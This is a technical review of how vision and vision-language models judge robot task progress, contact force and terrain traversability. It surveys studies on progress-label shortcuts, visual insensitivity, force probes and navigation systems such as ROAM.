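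### How demonstrations teach the look of progress

Reward models trained on robot video get numerical labels instead of captions, and those labels are often based on elapsed time. Robometer uses t/T, the frame number divided by the total number of frames. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns from the time between two frames of an expert video. *Event2Reward* (2026) also uses time as its numerical proxy for progress, but adds labels for trends and events.

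Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, show where the clock goes wrong. In one of their recordings, a two-armed robot smooths a garment, then a grasp slips and the wrinkles return, while the label keeps rising. Some policy training uses the change in progress over the next H frames to decide whether an action helped. With clock labels, that change is

$$\frac{t+H}{T} - \frac{t}{T} = \frac{H}{T}$$

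for every frame, so the slip counts as much as the smoothing.

The same state can also have different labels in different recordings. Suppose a garment lies flat 15 seconds into both a 30-second demonstration and a 60-second one. Its labels are then 0.5 and 0.25. A model that uses only the garment does best by predicting 0.375, which is wrong both times. If the slower operator worked at a wooden table, the model can reduce its error to zero by recognising the table. Zhao and colleagues warn of such shortcuts based on appearance, texture or execution speed.

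Successful demonstrations also make it hard for a model to learn about grip force. Human operators nearly always grip hard enough, so "the fingers are around the cup" and "the cup is secure" are true in the same frames. A model that has learned to recognise only the first gets almost every label right. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that adding successful demonstrations can leave a subtle boundary between success and failure unchanged.

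Developers have tried to block these shortcuts one at a time. *ReWiND* (2025) and *SARM* (2025) mark only the first frame with its position, so the network cannot read elapsed time from a frame's place in the sequence. In *ReWiND*, each training video also has an 80% chance of running partly backwards and a 20% chance of coming with a wrong instruction and a progress label of zero. These artificial failures differ from real ones. A rewound video shows the arm carrying a cup back to where it came from, not dropping it. A wrong instruction often names the wrong objects, which makes the mismatch easy to recognise, but when a robot puts the right cup in the wrong place, only one spatial relation distinguishes the failure from a success.

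UR-VC instead corrects the labels. For each frame, it finds similar-looking frames in other recordings and averages their clock labels. Across 150 recordings of garment folding, the corrected labels showed progress clearly falling over the next 1.7 seconds or so for 13.4% of frames, which clock labels can never show. Because the matching relies on image embeddings, a weak grip that looks like a sound one would receive the sound grip's label.

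The usual test of progress scores also rewards tracking elapsed time. Value-order correlation, which Ma and colleagues introduced with GVL, measures whether the scores rise in the order of the frames, so a model that raised its score with every frame would get a perfect result whatever the video showed. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) points out that the measure can penalise a model for correctly reporting a setback.

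### The Visual Insensitivity Gap

Generative VLMs can also ignore cues. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six open models from the LLaVA, Qwen and Idefics families. Three of the benchmarks ask about objects, basic visual properties, and charts or illusions; a fourth contains multiple-choice reasoning questions. For the three perceptual benchmarks, a program located the thing that the question asked about and blurred only that region. Zhang then measured how far the model's probabilities for the next word moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

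$$\text{VSI} = \text{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\big\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big)$$

Here x is the image, x_σ is the blurred version, and q is the question. The value was below 0.05, meaning almost no change, for 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. In a check on one model, blurring the whole image left only 6% of the answers this stable.

Zhang tested whether the encoders had registered the blur by training a probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from clean ones, using 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B had been insensitive to blur. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the images. The gap between the two rates was 66 to 71 percentage points for every model.

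This gap is easy to overinterpret. A probe that guessed at random would be right half the time, so a model whose answers never changed would have a gap of 0.5 even if its encoder retained nothing. The images were also selected because one model had barely reacted to them, which keeps the change rate low, at least for that model. Most importantly, the probe detects blur rather than the answer to the question. If a blurred spoon is still recognisable, the answer should stay the same. On the object questions, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth where it was least sensitive and on none of the fifth where it was most sensitive. On the questions about basic visual properties, it was wrong less often in the least sensitive fifth (15%) than in the most sensitive (25%). The gap shows that image changes visible to the encoder often don't affect the answer, but we can infer little from it about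 how often they should.

### Visual ignorance

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses image edits that change the correct answer. One pair shows an ordinary ostrich and an ostrich with three legs, and the question for both is how many legs the animal has. Across 197 such pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it got the ordinary image right, it gave the same familiar number for the edited image.

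The researchers then trained a probe for each layer of the language model to predict the count, using ordinary photographs in which the model had counted the objects correctly. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar number for an edited image (62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version), a reliable probe had assigned the true number a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer. These are ignored cues in the strict sense, since the probe recovered the correct answer itself. In the remaining cases, the model may have discarded the cue, or the probe may have failed to detect it.

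To test which layers affect the answer, Zhou and colleagues ran the 3-billion-parameter model on the ordinary image but replaced its internal state at the last word of the prompt, one layer at a time, with the state from the edited image. Swaps in the early and middle layers did little. The shift towards the edited count jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27 of 36, mostly in that layer's attention step, and reached 0.301 at the final layer. Some rise is inevitable, because a swap at the final layer has to reproduce the edited image's output, but it did not have to be so abrupt. The small final value means that even the complete edit hardly moved the answer.

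Training can change this. Reinforcement learning on such image pairs raised accuracy on the analysed questions from 11.6% to 65.2%. Transplanting only the middle layers of the trained model into the original gave 24.3%, so the later layers mattered too. Some of the gain may come from memorised answers, since the training used pairs from the same benchmark.

A separate experiment on twelve benchmarks blurred whole images in seven steps, until outlines disappeared. Depending on the model, 29% to 48% of answers stayed the same throughout. An unchanged answer doesn't by itself prove that a model ignored the image, but the three models still answered 34% to 38% of questions correctly without any image, compared with 55% to 68% with one.

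### The mirage argument

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation based on the training loss. They study "mirages", plausible answers about an image that is blank, missing or unrelated to the question. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the correct answer. The usual loss is the average of −ln(the probability the model gives to the correct answer). The lowest loss with the image is the conditional entropy H(A | Q, V), and the lowest loss from the question alone is H(A | Q). The difference is

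$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose the question is "Is the cup in the gripper?" and the answer is "yes" for 98% of the training images. A model that ignores the image and gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 has an average loss of 0.098, while a model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of zero. If the answers were split evenly, the gap between the best model that ignores the image and the perfect one would be 0.693. Collecting a thousand times more data with 98% "yes" answers would leave the gap at 0.098.

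Ahmed and colleagues conclude that more data from the same distribution cannot separate the two models, but this is strictly true only when the image adds nothing. If it adds a little, the model that uses the image still has the lower loss, and a perfect optimiser would find it. But real training starts from a language model that is already good at guessing from text, and a small reduction in loss does little to push it towards using the image.

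Their experiments fit this account, with some complications. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary questions with valid images raised its mirage rate on unsuitable images from 45% to 96%. None of those training examples included a refusal, so the rise may reflect a habit of always answering. But adding refusals to unanswerable text questions, without any unsuitable images, still left the rate at 77%. They also trained the model on the same questions paired with the right image, a blank one and two kinds of wrong image, with refusal as the correct response to the last three. This cut the rate to 6%. The theory recommends a loss term that directly contrasts right and wrong images, but training with that term as written left the rate near its original level.

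The full two-stage recipe reduced mirages in all 15 training runs, across ten base models. Wrong images of the same type as the right one remained the hardest case. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average mirage rate of 24% on those images and 0.4% on blank ones. It also refused 15% of valid images, up from 3%.

### From answering questions to scoring robots

RoboReward starts from Qwen3-VL, the family that includes one of Zhang's six models, so it could have inherited the same weakness. But its later training on robot videos may have fixed that weakness, since Zhou and colleagues changed their model's answers with a modest amount of targeted training. The question-answering results are therefore a reason to test reward models, but they can't be used to estimate how often those models fail.

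The text shortcut carries over to reward models that grade written answers about images. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained such models on three datasets and then tested them without the images. Accuracy on familiar kinds of data fell by only 2.8 percentage points on average. In one dataset, the bad answers were good answers with invented details added, which made them recognisable from their wording. Accuracy on the other datasets was 68% instead of 91%, and rose to 78.5% when Li and colleagues gave more weight to training examples that a text-only model got wrong.

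A robot progress model can't predict progress labels well from text alone. In every video of "put the mug in the sink", the clock labels run from 0 to 1 while the sentence stays the same. The model therefore has to use other information, and elapsed time or the rough arrangement of the arm and objects is often enough. The mirage formula still applies if Q stands for all of this easy information, V for a fine cue such as the bulge of a pad, and A for the label.

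Some tests on moving scenes give similar evidence. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested driving models with five frames and found that shuffling the earlier ones usually made little difference, so the models gained little from the order of events. Liang and colleagues tested 27 robot evaluators and found that general-purpose VLMs noticed setbacks far more readily when the robot dropped an object than when it put one in the wrong place, a mistake that looks like progress. Most evaluators that compared pairs of frames also reported progress from views that showed nothing of the task, whereas VLMs that received the frames as a sequence gave nearly constant scores on such views.

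For the soft-padded gripper, suppose that 2% of the training grips that look closed are too weak, and that the pads show which ones. Learning to read the pads then lowers the loss by at most 0.098 per example, and adding more demonstrations with the same share of weak grips doesn't raise that limit. If the engineers record more weak grips, label them with a force sensor and make them half of the examples, reading the pads can lower the loss by up to 0.693 per example.

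## Contact force: comparing models with force sensors

Researchers can use force sensors to supply training labels and to test what a model has already learned. If a camera and a force sensor record the same contact, they can check how much of the measured force is recoverable from the model's features. Tristram and colleagues did this in November 2026 for 13 models, some in more than one version, using two public datasets.

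### Video with measured forces

*Hoi!* (Engelbracht, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,048 recordings of people opening and closing doors, drawers, fridges and other jointed furniture, mostly in a furniture store. The recordings cover 381 moving parts in 38 locations. People operated each part in several ways, including with a bare hand and with a hand-held robot gripper that has a force sensor at its wrist. Tristram and colleagues used the recordings made with this gripper, from one camera worn by the person (the human view) and another mounted on the gripper (the gripper view).

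*RH20T* (Fang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 110,000 recordings of robot arms that volunteers steered by remote control through 147 tasks, many involving firm contact, such as cutting or plugging something in. A wrist sensor measured force 100 times a second. Tristram and colleagues used about 13 hours of these recordings for training and 39 hours for evaluation, all from the camera on the robot's hand. For Hoi!, they had 50 minutes for training and 34 minutes for evaluation.

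In both datasets the sensor is at the wrist, so it measures the pull on a door or the push on a button but not how hard the fingers squeeze. Pulls and pushes are probably easier to judge by eye than grip force, since they often move something.

### The readout and its three scores

Tristram and colleagues kept the models frozen and cut the video into clips of 8.5 seconds, each divided into 32 time steps. At every step, a model turns the image into features for many small patches. The probe computes a weighted sum of each patch's features and keeps the highest result:

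$$\hat{u}_t = \max_k \left(w^{\top} z_{t,k} + b\right)$$

Here z_{t,k} is the feature vector of patch k at step t, and training adjusts only w and b. Taking the maximum lets the probe find the patch where contact happens without anyone marking it. A fixed conversion then turns û into newtons. Tristram and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer they examined and chose the best layer using validation scenes.

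They scored the predictions in three ways:

- **When does the gripper apply force?** A step counts as contact if the sensor measured at least 2 newtons. The AUROC shows how well the predicted force separates these steps from the rest.
- **How does the force change?** The correlation r compares the rise and fall of predicted and measured force within each contact. It is 1 if the two move in exact proportion and around 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores scale, so a prediction that is always half the true force still gets 1.
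- **How large is the force?** R² compares the squared errors of the predictions with those of a constant guess, the mean contact force ȳ:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. R² is negative if the predictions have a larger total squared error than guessing the mean would.

Suppose a door takes 4, then 8, then 12 newtons to pull open, and the probe predicts 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1. The squared errors add up to 4 + 25 + 64 = 93, while guessing the mean of 8 newtons every time gives 16 + 0 + 16 = 32. R² is therefore 1 − 93/32, or about −1.9. This probe could be used to find the moment of greatest force, but not to check whether the pull stayed under 10 newtons.

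### Contact is easier to detect than force

Every probe detected contact better than chance. In the gripper view of Hoi!, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.92. The two highest scores came from encoders that process each image separately, which makes sense because a single frame can show a gripper closed around a handle. On RH20T, the range was 0.71 to 0.76. A reference method that received no video and predicted the typical force for the task reached 0.68 there, so much of the detection on RH20T needs no image.

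The best correlation was 0.53 on Hoi! and 0.20 on RH20T. Both came from V-JEPA 2.1, a video encoder that learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. Some of the 0.53 reflects the start and end of contact, because each contact episode includes about half a second before and after the contact. When Tristram and colleagues counted only the steps at or above 2 newtons, V-JEPA's correlation in the gripper view fell to 0.27, and that of the image encoder DINOv3 fell from 0.41 to 0.13. On RH20T this made little difference, but correlations were much higher for stronger contacts. No model exceeded 0.04 in contacts that peaked below 5 newtons, which were 45% of the total, while the best models reached 0.48 in those that peaked above 20 newtons.

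No model explained more than 17% of the variance in contact force. V-JEPA had an R² of 0.17 in the gripper view of Hoi! and 0.13 on RH20T. With an R² of 0.17, the typical error is still about 91% (√0.83) as large as the error from always guessing the mean. R² was negative for 13 of the 16 model versions in the gripper view and for all 16 in the human view. Errors were largest in the top tenth of forces, where even the best probes were off by about 6 newtons on average.

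Poor calibration does not fully explain the low scores. A probe could follow the force well but report it on the wrong scale, like the one in the door example, so Tristram and colleagues rescaled every probe's output to fit the evaluation data as closely as possible. Even with this unfair advantage, V-JEPA reached only 0.19 on Hoi! in the gripper view, and nothing else exceeded 0.06.

### Cameras and kinds of model

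The models include image encoders, which process single frames, and video encoders, which process clips. Others are video generators, which are trained to produce video, and vision-language-action models, which are VLMs extended to output robot movements. The table gives representative results.

| Model | Kind | r, human view | r, gripper view | r, RH20T | R², gripper view | R², RH20T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
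| DINOv3 | Image encoder | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Video encoder | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Video encoder | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | Video generator | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| DreamZero | Wan, trained further on robot data | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | VLM | 0.16 | 0.33 | not tested | −0.12 | not tested |
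| GR00T N1.7 | Vision-language-action | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| π0 | Vision-language-action | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.07 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| OpenVLA | Vision-language-action | 0.09 | 0.15 | not tested | −0.06 | not tested |

Hoi! has only six evaluation scenes, so differences of a few hundredths in its columns mean little.

Every model had a higher correlation from the gripper view than from the human view, where the contact area is small and the hand often covers it. For a particular contact, however, the human view can be more accurate. During one push that peaked at 20.9 newtons, V-JEPA's readout was 18.2 from the human view and 6.4 from the gripper view.

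Video helps models track a changing force. The effect is clearest on RH20T, where both video encoders more than doubled DINOv3's correlation. Model size matters less, since V-JEPA, with about a billion parameters, outperformed video generators with up to 14 billion.

Training on robot data mostly made no difference. The study compares four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version trained further on robot data. In three pairs, the correlations were within one standard error of each other. DreamZero beat its base model, Wan, in the gripper view of Hoi! but not on RH20T. The two models also process video differently, so the improvement on Hoi! may not come from the robot data.

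The vision-language-action models did worst, and Tristram and colleagues suggest two reasons. A model can imitate a demonstrated movement without representing the force behind it. The image encoders in these models were also trained by alignment with language, which favours recognising what is in the scene over detecting subtle signs of contact. The second reason would extend the argument about captions from CLIP to robot models, but it is a hypothesis that no experiment in the study isolates. The layer-by-layer results are consistent with it. At the image encoder's output, the gripper-view correlation was between 0.10 and 0.18 for the language-based models, compared with about 0.35 in the later layers of DINOv3. But these encoders also differ in ways unrelated to language. A direct test would train one encoder twice on the same images, with and without captions.

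The study didn't include any model trained to score robots, so Cosmos-Reason2 is the closest it has to a reward model. The correlation rose to about 0.35 over the first half of its language model and fell again over the second half. With video input, the correlation was close to zero from layer 23 of 28 onwards. The probe reads only the features at image positions, so the information may have moved to the text positions instead of disappearing.

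### What a linear probe can miss

Tristram and colleagues also trained a readout with attention layers and about 4.3 million parameters on the human view, to check whether the linear probe was too simple. For V-JEPA, it raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 and R² from −0.14 to 0.07, so the linear probe had missed some of the force information in its features. R² stayed negative for the other encoders, and the correlation fell for two of them. The 724 training clips may have been too few for a readout of that size.

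When the measured force was below the training median, every probe on Hoi! was less accurate than a constant guess, because the probes responded to the gripper's approach and to motion without contact. In a recording of a robot pressing a power strip's button, the highest-scoring patches lay partly in the background. Tristram and colleagues suspect that the probes had picked up the forward motion.

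A probe on a frozen model also can't show how much force information the video contains. To recover some of the information the encoder had left unused, Tristram and colleagues added 15 million trainable parameters to V-JEPA and trained them on the RH20T measurements. On RH20T itself, the correlation at the final layer rose from 0.19 to 0.33 and R² from 0.10 to 0.23. The video may lack the information needed to explain the remaining 77% of the variance, or the model may still not be using it.

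They then applied the RH20T readout to Hoi! without further training. In the gripper view, the correlation was 0.21 with the fine-tuned encoder and 0.03 with the frozen one, but R² was strongly negative for both. The timing of the force transferred to new objects and a new gripper, but its size did not. One reason is that the readout still used RH20T's force scale, which came from other sensors and robots.

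A new readout trained on Hoi! corrects the scale. Its correlation was 0.52 on the fine-tuned encoder's final layer and 0.43 on the frozen encoder's final layer, but any gain in R² was too small to distinguish from noise. The frozen encoder had already reached 0.53 at its best layer, so on Hoi!, fine-tuning may mainly have carried existing information through to the output. That would still help a reward model, because its score depends on the output. Fine-tuning made no difference in the human view.

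### Systems trained to estimate force

Other researchers have built systems specifically to estimate force from images, with better results under narrower conditions. In *PressureVision*, Grady, Tang and colleagues (2022) filmed 36 people pressing their bare hands on a flat pressure sensor and trained a network to predict a pressure map from a single image. Skin offers good cues because a fingertip under pressure turns pale, its pad widens and its last joint bends backwards. On six people outside the training data, the network correctly judged whether the hand was touching the surface in 96.2% of frames, compared with 53.7% for always answering "no contact".

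The network's estimates of force were less accurate. When the participants pressed hard, the measured force averaged 8.16 newtons and the estimate 5.73. When they pressed lightly, the measured force averaged 3.24 newtons and the estimate 3.63. The estimates were in the right order, but the gap between them was less than half the measured gap, the same compression that Tristram and colleagues found in most of their probes. The network also usually predicted zero pressure for parts of the hand out of sight.

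Blurring small areas of the image changed the network's output most when those areas were near the contact. This suggests that the network relied on the skin and shadows there rather than on an artifact of the recording setup.

Later systems worked under less restrictive conditions. Grady, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *PressureVision++*, told people how to press and used those instructions as rough labels instead of sensor readings, which let them collect images on many kinds of surface. Zhao, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *EgoPressure*, filmed 21 people with a head-mounted camera and seven fixed ones, though still on a flat touchpad. Giving the network an estimate of the hand's pose improved the overlap between predicted and measured pressure maps by more than 5%. *HOPE* (2026) uses video of hands holding objects and models how the pressure changes over time.

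*EgoPHI* estimates forces on hands and objects from a single head-camera image and a 3D model of the object. Its training labels come from a simulation that treats contact as a spring, so the force increases as a point on the hand reaches further into a thin zone around the object. The stiffness is the same for every object. The labels depend only on the shapes and positions of the hand and the object, so two grips with the same pose get the same label however hard the person squeezes.

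The *EgoPHI* researchers also built a transparent cube and cylinder that light up the skin more brightly the harder someone presses. When eight people handled them, the average error in estimated force was 0.48 newtons for the cube and 1.35 for the cylinder, compared with about 4 newtons on the simulated test data. The forces were small, however, averaging 1.6 newtons on the cube and 1.0 on the cylinder in the matching simulation. The researchers acknowledge that using only two simple objects may also have lowered the error.

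A rigid metal finger doesn't turn pale or widen under pressure, so the visual cues that help in judging a bare hand's contact force are of little use for most robot grippers.

### Asking a VLM for newtons

Tristram and colleagues also asked four general-purpose models directly for the peak force in newtons. Each model received 16 frames from one of the 131 human-view contacts in Hoi! and a short description of the setup, but no examples or indication of the usual range.

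| Model | Average error | What it answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 N | Ranked the contacts best (correlation 0.46 across contacts) but overestimated almost all of them |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.7 N | Plausible values nearly unrelated to the true ones (correlation 0.09) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not stated | 0 newtons for 77 of the 131 contacts |
| Qwen3.5-9B | not stated | A usable number for 94 contacts, of which 75 were either 5 or 10 newtons |

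Predicting the median peak from the training data for every contact would have given an average error of 6.7 newtons. Claude's error was lower even though its estimates didn't distinguish strong contacts from weak ones, which is possible because a well-chosen typical value produces a low average error. GPT-6 Astra had the largest stated error, but it may be more useful than Claude for a reward based on comparisons because its estimates gave some indication of which contact was stronger. Its score of 0.46 isn't comparable to the probes' 0.53, which measures changes within one contact. A few measured examples in the prompt might also correct its scale, but this experiment didn't include any.

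Examples did help with a related question in *Exp-Force* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which asked VLMs to estimate the smallest grip force that would lift an object from one photograph taken before the gripper touched it. A robot measured the true force for 129 household objects by lifting each one with a very light grip and tightening whenever its fingers detected a slip. Without examples, the average error was 1.86 newtons for GPT-5.2, 1.14 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a handful of similar objects and their measured forces in the prompt, the errors fell to 0.56, 0.46 and 0.43 respectively.

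The models usually recognised the object but got the physics wrong. One model identified an opened box of crackers, guessed a friction coefficient of about 0.6 and applied the textbook formula for rigid fingers. Its answer of 5.5 newtons was 2.75 times the necessary force, and the robot crushed the box. The gripper's soft fingers wrap around objects and hold them much better than the formula predicts.

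In 150 trials with 30 objects, examples raised the share of suitable forces from 63% to 87%. They also raised the share of grips that were too weak, from 3% to 11%.

Most of this improvement seems to come from having measurements for that particular gripper. A small network trained on frozen DINOv3 features, without any language model, had an error of 0.50 newtons, though Shang and colleagues chose its settings in a way that favoured it. This is compatible with DINOv3's poor results on Hoi! and RH20T, where the task was to estimate the force a gripper was applying at a given moment. That force depends on the gripper's controller and on what resists it, whereas the force an object needs depends largely on what the object is, which image encoders recognise well.

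Engelbracht and colleagues found that such estimates can carry over poorly to new objects. They tested ForceSight, a model that predicts the force needed for an instruction such as "open the drawer" from a colour and depth image. Its typical error was 0.40 newtons on its developers' dataset, but on Hoi! it was more than 2.2 newtons. The error was largest, at about 3.5 newtons, in a kitchen with a fridge and an oven, both of which take a strong pull.

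### From a force estimate to a reward

A probe can recover some information about force from V-JEPA's features, but a grade or progress score built on those features might not depend on force.

A score that used force would also need the force at which each object breaks. Shang and colleagues' method estimates only the lower limit on force, such as the 1 newton needed to lift a champagne glass.

The tendency to underestimate strong forces would be a particular problem in training. In one Hoi! recording, a sustained push peaked at 19.6 newtons, but no readout went above 7. A reward that deducted points for any estimated force over 10 newtons would not penalize that push.

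## Traversability and load balance: tests on images

Researchers can compare a model's force estimate with a sensor reading in newtons. Such measurements are scarcer for traversability and load balance, so most tests compare a model with human opinion or a physics simulator. Most also use general-purpose VLMs or navigation systems instead of reward models, but they still show which physical judgements these models make well or badly from images.

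### Puddles and human ratings

Germann, Mints and Neubert (2025), in *Towards Zero-Shot Terrain Traversability Estimation*, collected 195 images showing 254 puddles and other bodies of water. Seven people rated each body of water for two robots, the wheeled Husky A200 and the four-legged Unitree B1, judging whether the robot could cross without getting stuck or damaged. The ratings were 1 (smooth), 2 (rough), 3 (bumpy) and 4 (impassable).

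Four VLMs then rated the same water zero-shot, without training on the task. Three were small enough to run on a robot (LLaVA 1.6, LLaVA-Phi3-Mini and MiniCPM-V 2.6), and the fourth was GPT-4o. Each received the image, hand-made outlines of the water, a description of the robot and the rating scale. Germann and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's ratings in a class that are right with the share of that class it finds, and is 1 at best. No model exceeded 0.51 on any class. The small models' ratings also changed with the wording of the prompt, and some prompts produced no rating. All four models date from 2024, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

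The human ratings have held up better. In most cases the standard deviation of the seven ratings was below 1, which Germann and colleagues regard as reasonable consensus. That is a loose standard on a four-point scale. If two people rate a puddle as smooth, two as rough and three as bumpy, the standard deviation is only about 0.8. Ratings spread evenly over all four grades give 1.1.

No robot drove through the water, so nobody knows which raters were right, and even a model that matched their average rating perfectly could send a robot into a deep hole. Germann and colleagues call the task ill-posed because the raters had only the picture, which doesn't show how deep a muddy puddle is or how firm the ground is beneath it. They also note that the raters had no shared criteria for the grades. The low F1 scores therefore reflect the models' own mistakes, facts the picture doesn't show, and disagreement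 about what "rough" means.

### Learning from comparisons

Poor zero-shot scores don't show what a model can do after adapting to a particular kind of terrain. Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation*, keep a VLM frozen and train a small estimator of about 8,200 parameters on its features. The estimator stores 16 reference directions μ_k in the feature space, each with a traversability value t_k between 0 and 1. An image patch with features x then receives the score

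$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi_k(x)\, t_k, \qquad \pi_k(x) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, \mu_k \cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa\, \mu_j \cdot x}}$$

A patch that closely resembles the direction for asphalt gets a score close to asphalt's value. The number κ controls how strongly the best match outweighs the others.

Training starts with 307 comparisons between descriptions of terrain, written by a language model, which set the initial values without any images. Then people's comparisons of points in real images adjust both the values and the directions. Each person records which of two points is easier to cross, or that they are equally easy. Comparing points avoids one of the problems with the puddle ratings, because people can agree that grass is harder to cross than a path without agreeing on what counts as "rough".

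The test data came from WayFAST, a collection of mostly off-road scenes. Schwaiger and colleagues measured how often the estimator's comparisons differed from people's, treating two scores as equal if they were within 0.25 of each other. The estimator disagreed with people on 26.3% of pairs after the first stage and on 12.3% after the second. An older system that trained a whole network on the same comparisons disagreed on 12.5%.

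People labelled 65% of the test pairs as equal, so an estimator that gave every patch the same score would disagree with them on only 35%. The VLM prompted with the single word "tarmac", the best of the prompts tried, was almost no better and disagreed with them on 34.4%. The language stage therefore helped somewhat, and the image comparisons helped much more.

This is good evidence that adaptation makes traversability estimates agree better with human judgments. It doesn't show that the estimates predict whether a robot slips or gets stuck, because the human raters also worked from images. Schwaiger and colleagues point out that comparisons could come from a robot's own experience instead. If a robot sank in one puddle and crossed another, the label would record a physical difference that no human rater could see. The estimator could learn from that label only if the puddles also looked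 different in some way.

### A hike in the Alps

A VLM can guide a robot a long way without resolving such differences. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, by Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026), describes ROAM, a system for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Every 10 seconds, a VLM receives a description of the robot and images from its front and rear cameras. It returns labels such as "gravel path" or "water", each with a risk from 0 to 1. A faster network estimates the probability of each label at each pixel, and the pixel's risk is the average of the labels' risks, weighted by these probabilities. If a path has a risk of 0.1 and grass 0.5, a pixel that is equally likely to be either gets 0.3. ROAM adds these values to a height map made with depth cameras and a laser scanner, and two trained policies use the map to choose a route and place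 the feet.

The robot descended 1,220 metres over a 10.1-kilometre trail near Zermatt and walked without human help 96.7% of the time. On a 2.4-kilometre lakeside walk the figure was 97.5%. The operators had to intervene five times. Miki and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to the network that labels pixels, one to a gate the robot couldn't fit through, and none to the VLM's judgement of risk.

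The VLM was much worse at drawing a route itself. On 27 test images, Miki and colleagues compared routes planned from its risk labels with routes it gave as pixel coordinates. On the label-based routes, 99.1% of pixels lay on safe ground, compared with 71.4% or 67.0% on the coordinate routes, depending on the prompt. A straight line to the goal had 90.0% of its pixels on safe ground.

Risk labels assign the same risk to every patch of ground with the same label. To give firm and loose gravel different risks, the system would need separate labels for them, and the image would have to show the difference. ROAM's prompt discourages such fine distinctions by telling the VLM not to use similar labels, such as "gravel path" and "rocky ground", in the same image. Miki and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot express the different risks of thin ice, deep mud and loose gravel, which they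 think a robot has to learn largely through physical contact. They did not measure the effect of this limitation. The hikes don't measure it either, since the robot was told that it could not cross water and usually kept to the path. Avoiding all water is a sensible way to deal with unknown depth, but it makes the robot detour around every shallow puddle.

### Stairs and stated limits

The traversability of a staircase depends on the height of its steps, which is more visible. Miki and colleagues took 27 photographs of staircases with steps between 13 and 18 centimetres high, and gave three generations of Gemini the rule that the robot could not climb steps above a certain height. This directly tests whether a VLM uses information about the robot that an engineer puts in the prompt.

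With a limit of 10 centimetres, every staircase had steps that were too high. Gemini 3.0 and 3.5 gave all of them the maximum risk, but Gemini 2.5 often assigned a risk of only 0.1 to 0.25. With a limit of 15 centimetres, the newer models correctly rejected steps of 17 or 18 centimetres but repeatedly accepted steps of 15.5 or 16. Gemini 2.5 accepted every staircase.

When Miki and colleagues asked the models for the step height directly, the average error was about 1.8 centimetres for Gemini 2.5 and 0.7 for the newer models. The smaller error is good for an estimate from one photograph, which shows a staircase's proportions but not its absolute size. But it still matters near the climbing limit, where a 15.5-centimetre step estimated at 15.0 would be wrongly judged climbable. The estimates also changed with the camera's position. ROAM therefore measures step height with its depth cameras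 and laser scanner.

So newer models have improved at following a stated limit and at estimating height. Neither improvement would help with thin ice, because the photograph may not show how thick the ice is.

### When geometry misses what the image shows

Depth sensors have the opposite weakness. They measure the height of a cardboard box well but don't detect that it is cardboard. Tests of SABER, the walking controller with an added map channel for forbidden surfaces, show how much this can matter. Palanivelu and colleagues ran it in simulation on five kinds of terrain and counted how often a foot touched something forbidden in each 10-second walk. The full system averaged 1.04 contacts, while a version without the channel or the training penalties that refer to it averaged 13.51.

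Both versions completed about 91% of the walks and covered about the same distance, so a test that measured only whether the robot kept walking would not have shown the difference between them.

Palanivelu and colleagues trained the controller on terrain where some pipes were forbidden and others, identical in shape, were allowed, so it could not rely on shape. The real robot then crossed a row of concrete rails and cardboard boxes of similar height, stepping only on the rails. On a tiled path with grass between the tiles, it kept its feet on the tiles, but it stepped on the grass when the researchers switched off the image recognition.

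A network trained on more than 6,000 labelled images, not a VLM, did the image recognition here. The task also suits a camera unusually well because the engineers had written the rule in terms of visible classes (no boxes, no pipes, no grass), so recognising the object was enough to determine whether the robot could step on it. Visible semantics and control semantics therefore coincide here, but they would differ if the rule were "step only on boxes that can bear 60 kilograms".

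### Walking into walls

He and colleagues measured the physical executability gap, the difference between what a navigation agent plans and what a robot could carry out, by changing one rule in a simulator. The permissive rule lets an agent slide along a wall, while the strict rule makes it stop there. They kept the trained agents, buildings, written directions and definition of success the same.

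| Agent | Success, permissive | Success, strict | Contacts per 100 steps, permissive | Contacts per 100 steps, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | 57.1% | 30.3% | 22.6 | 67.9 |
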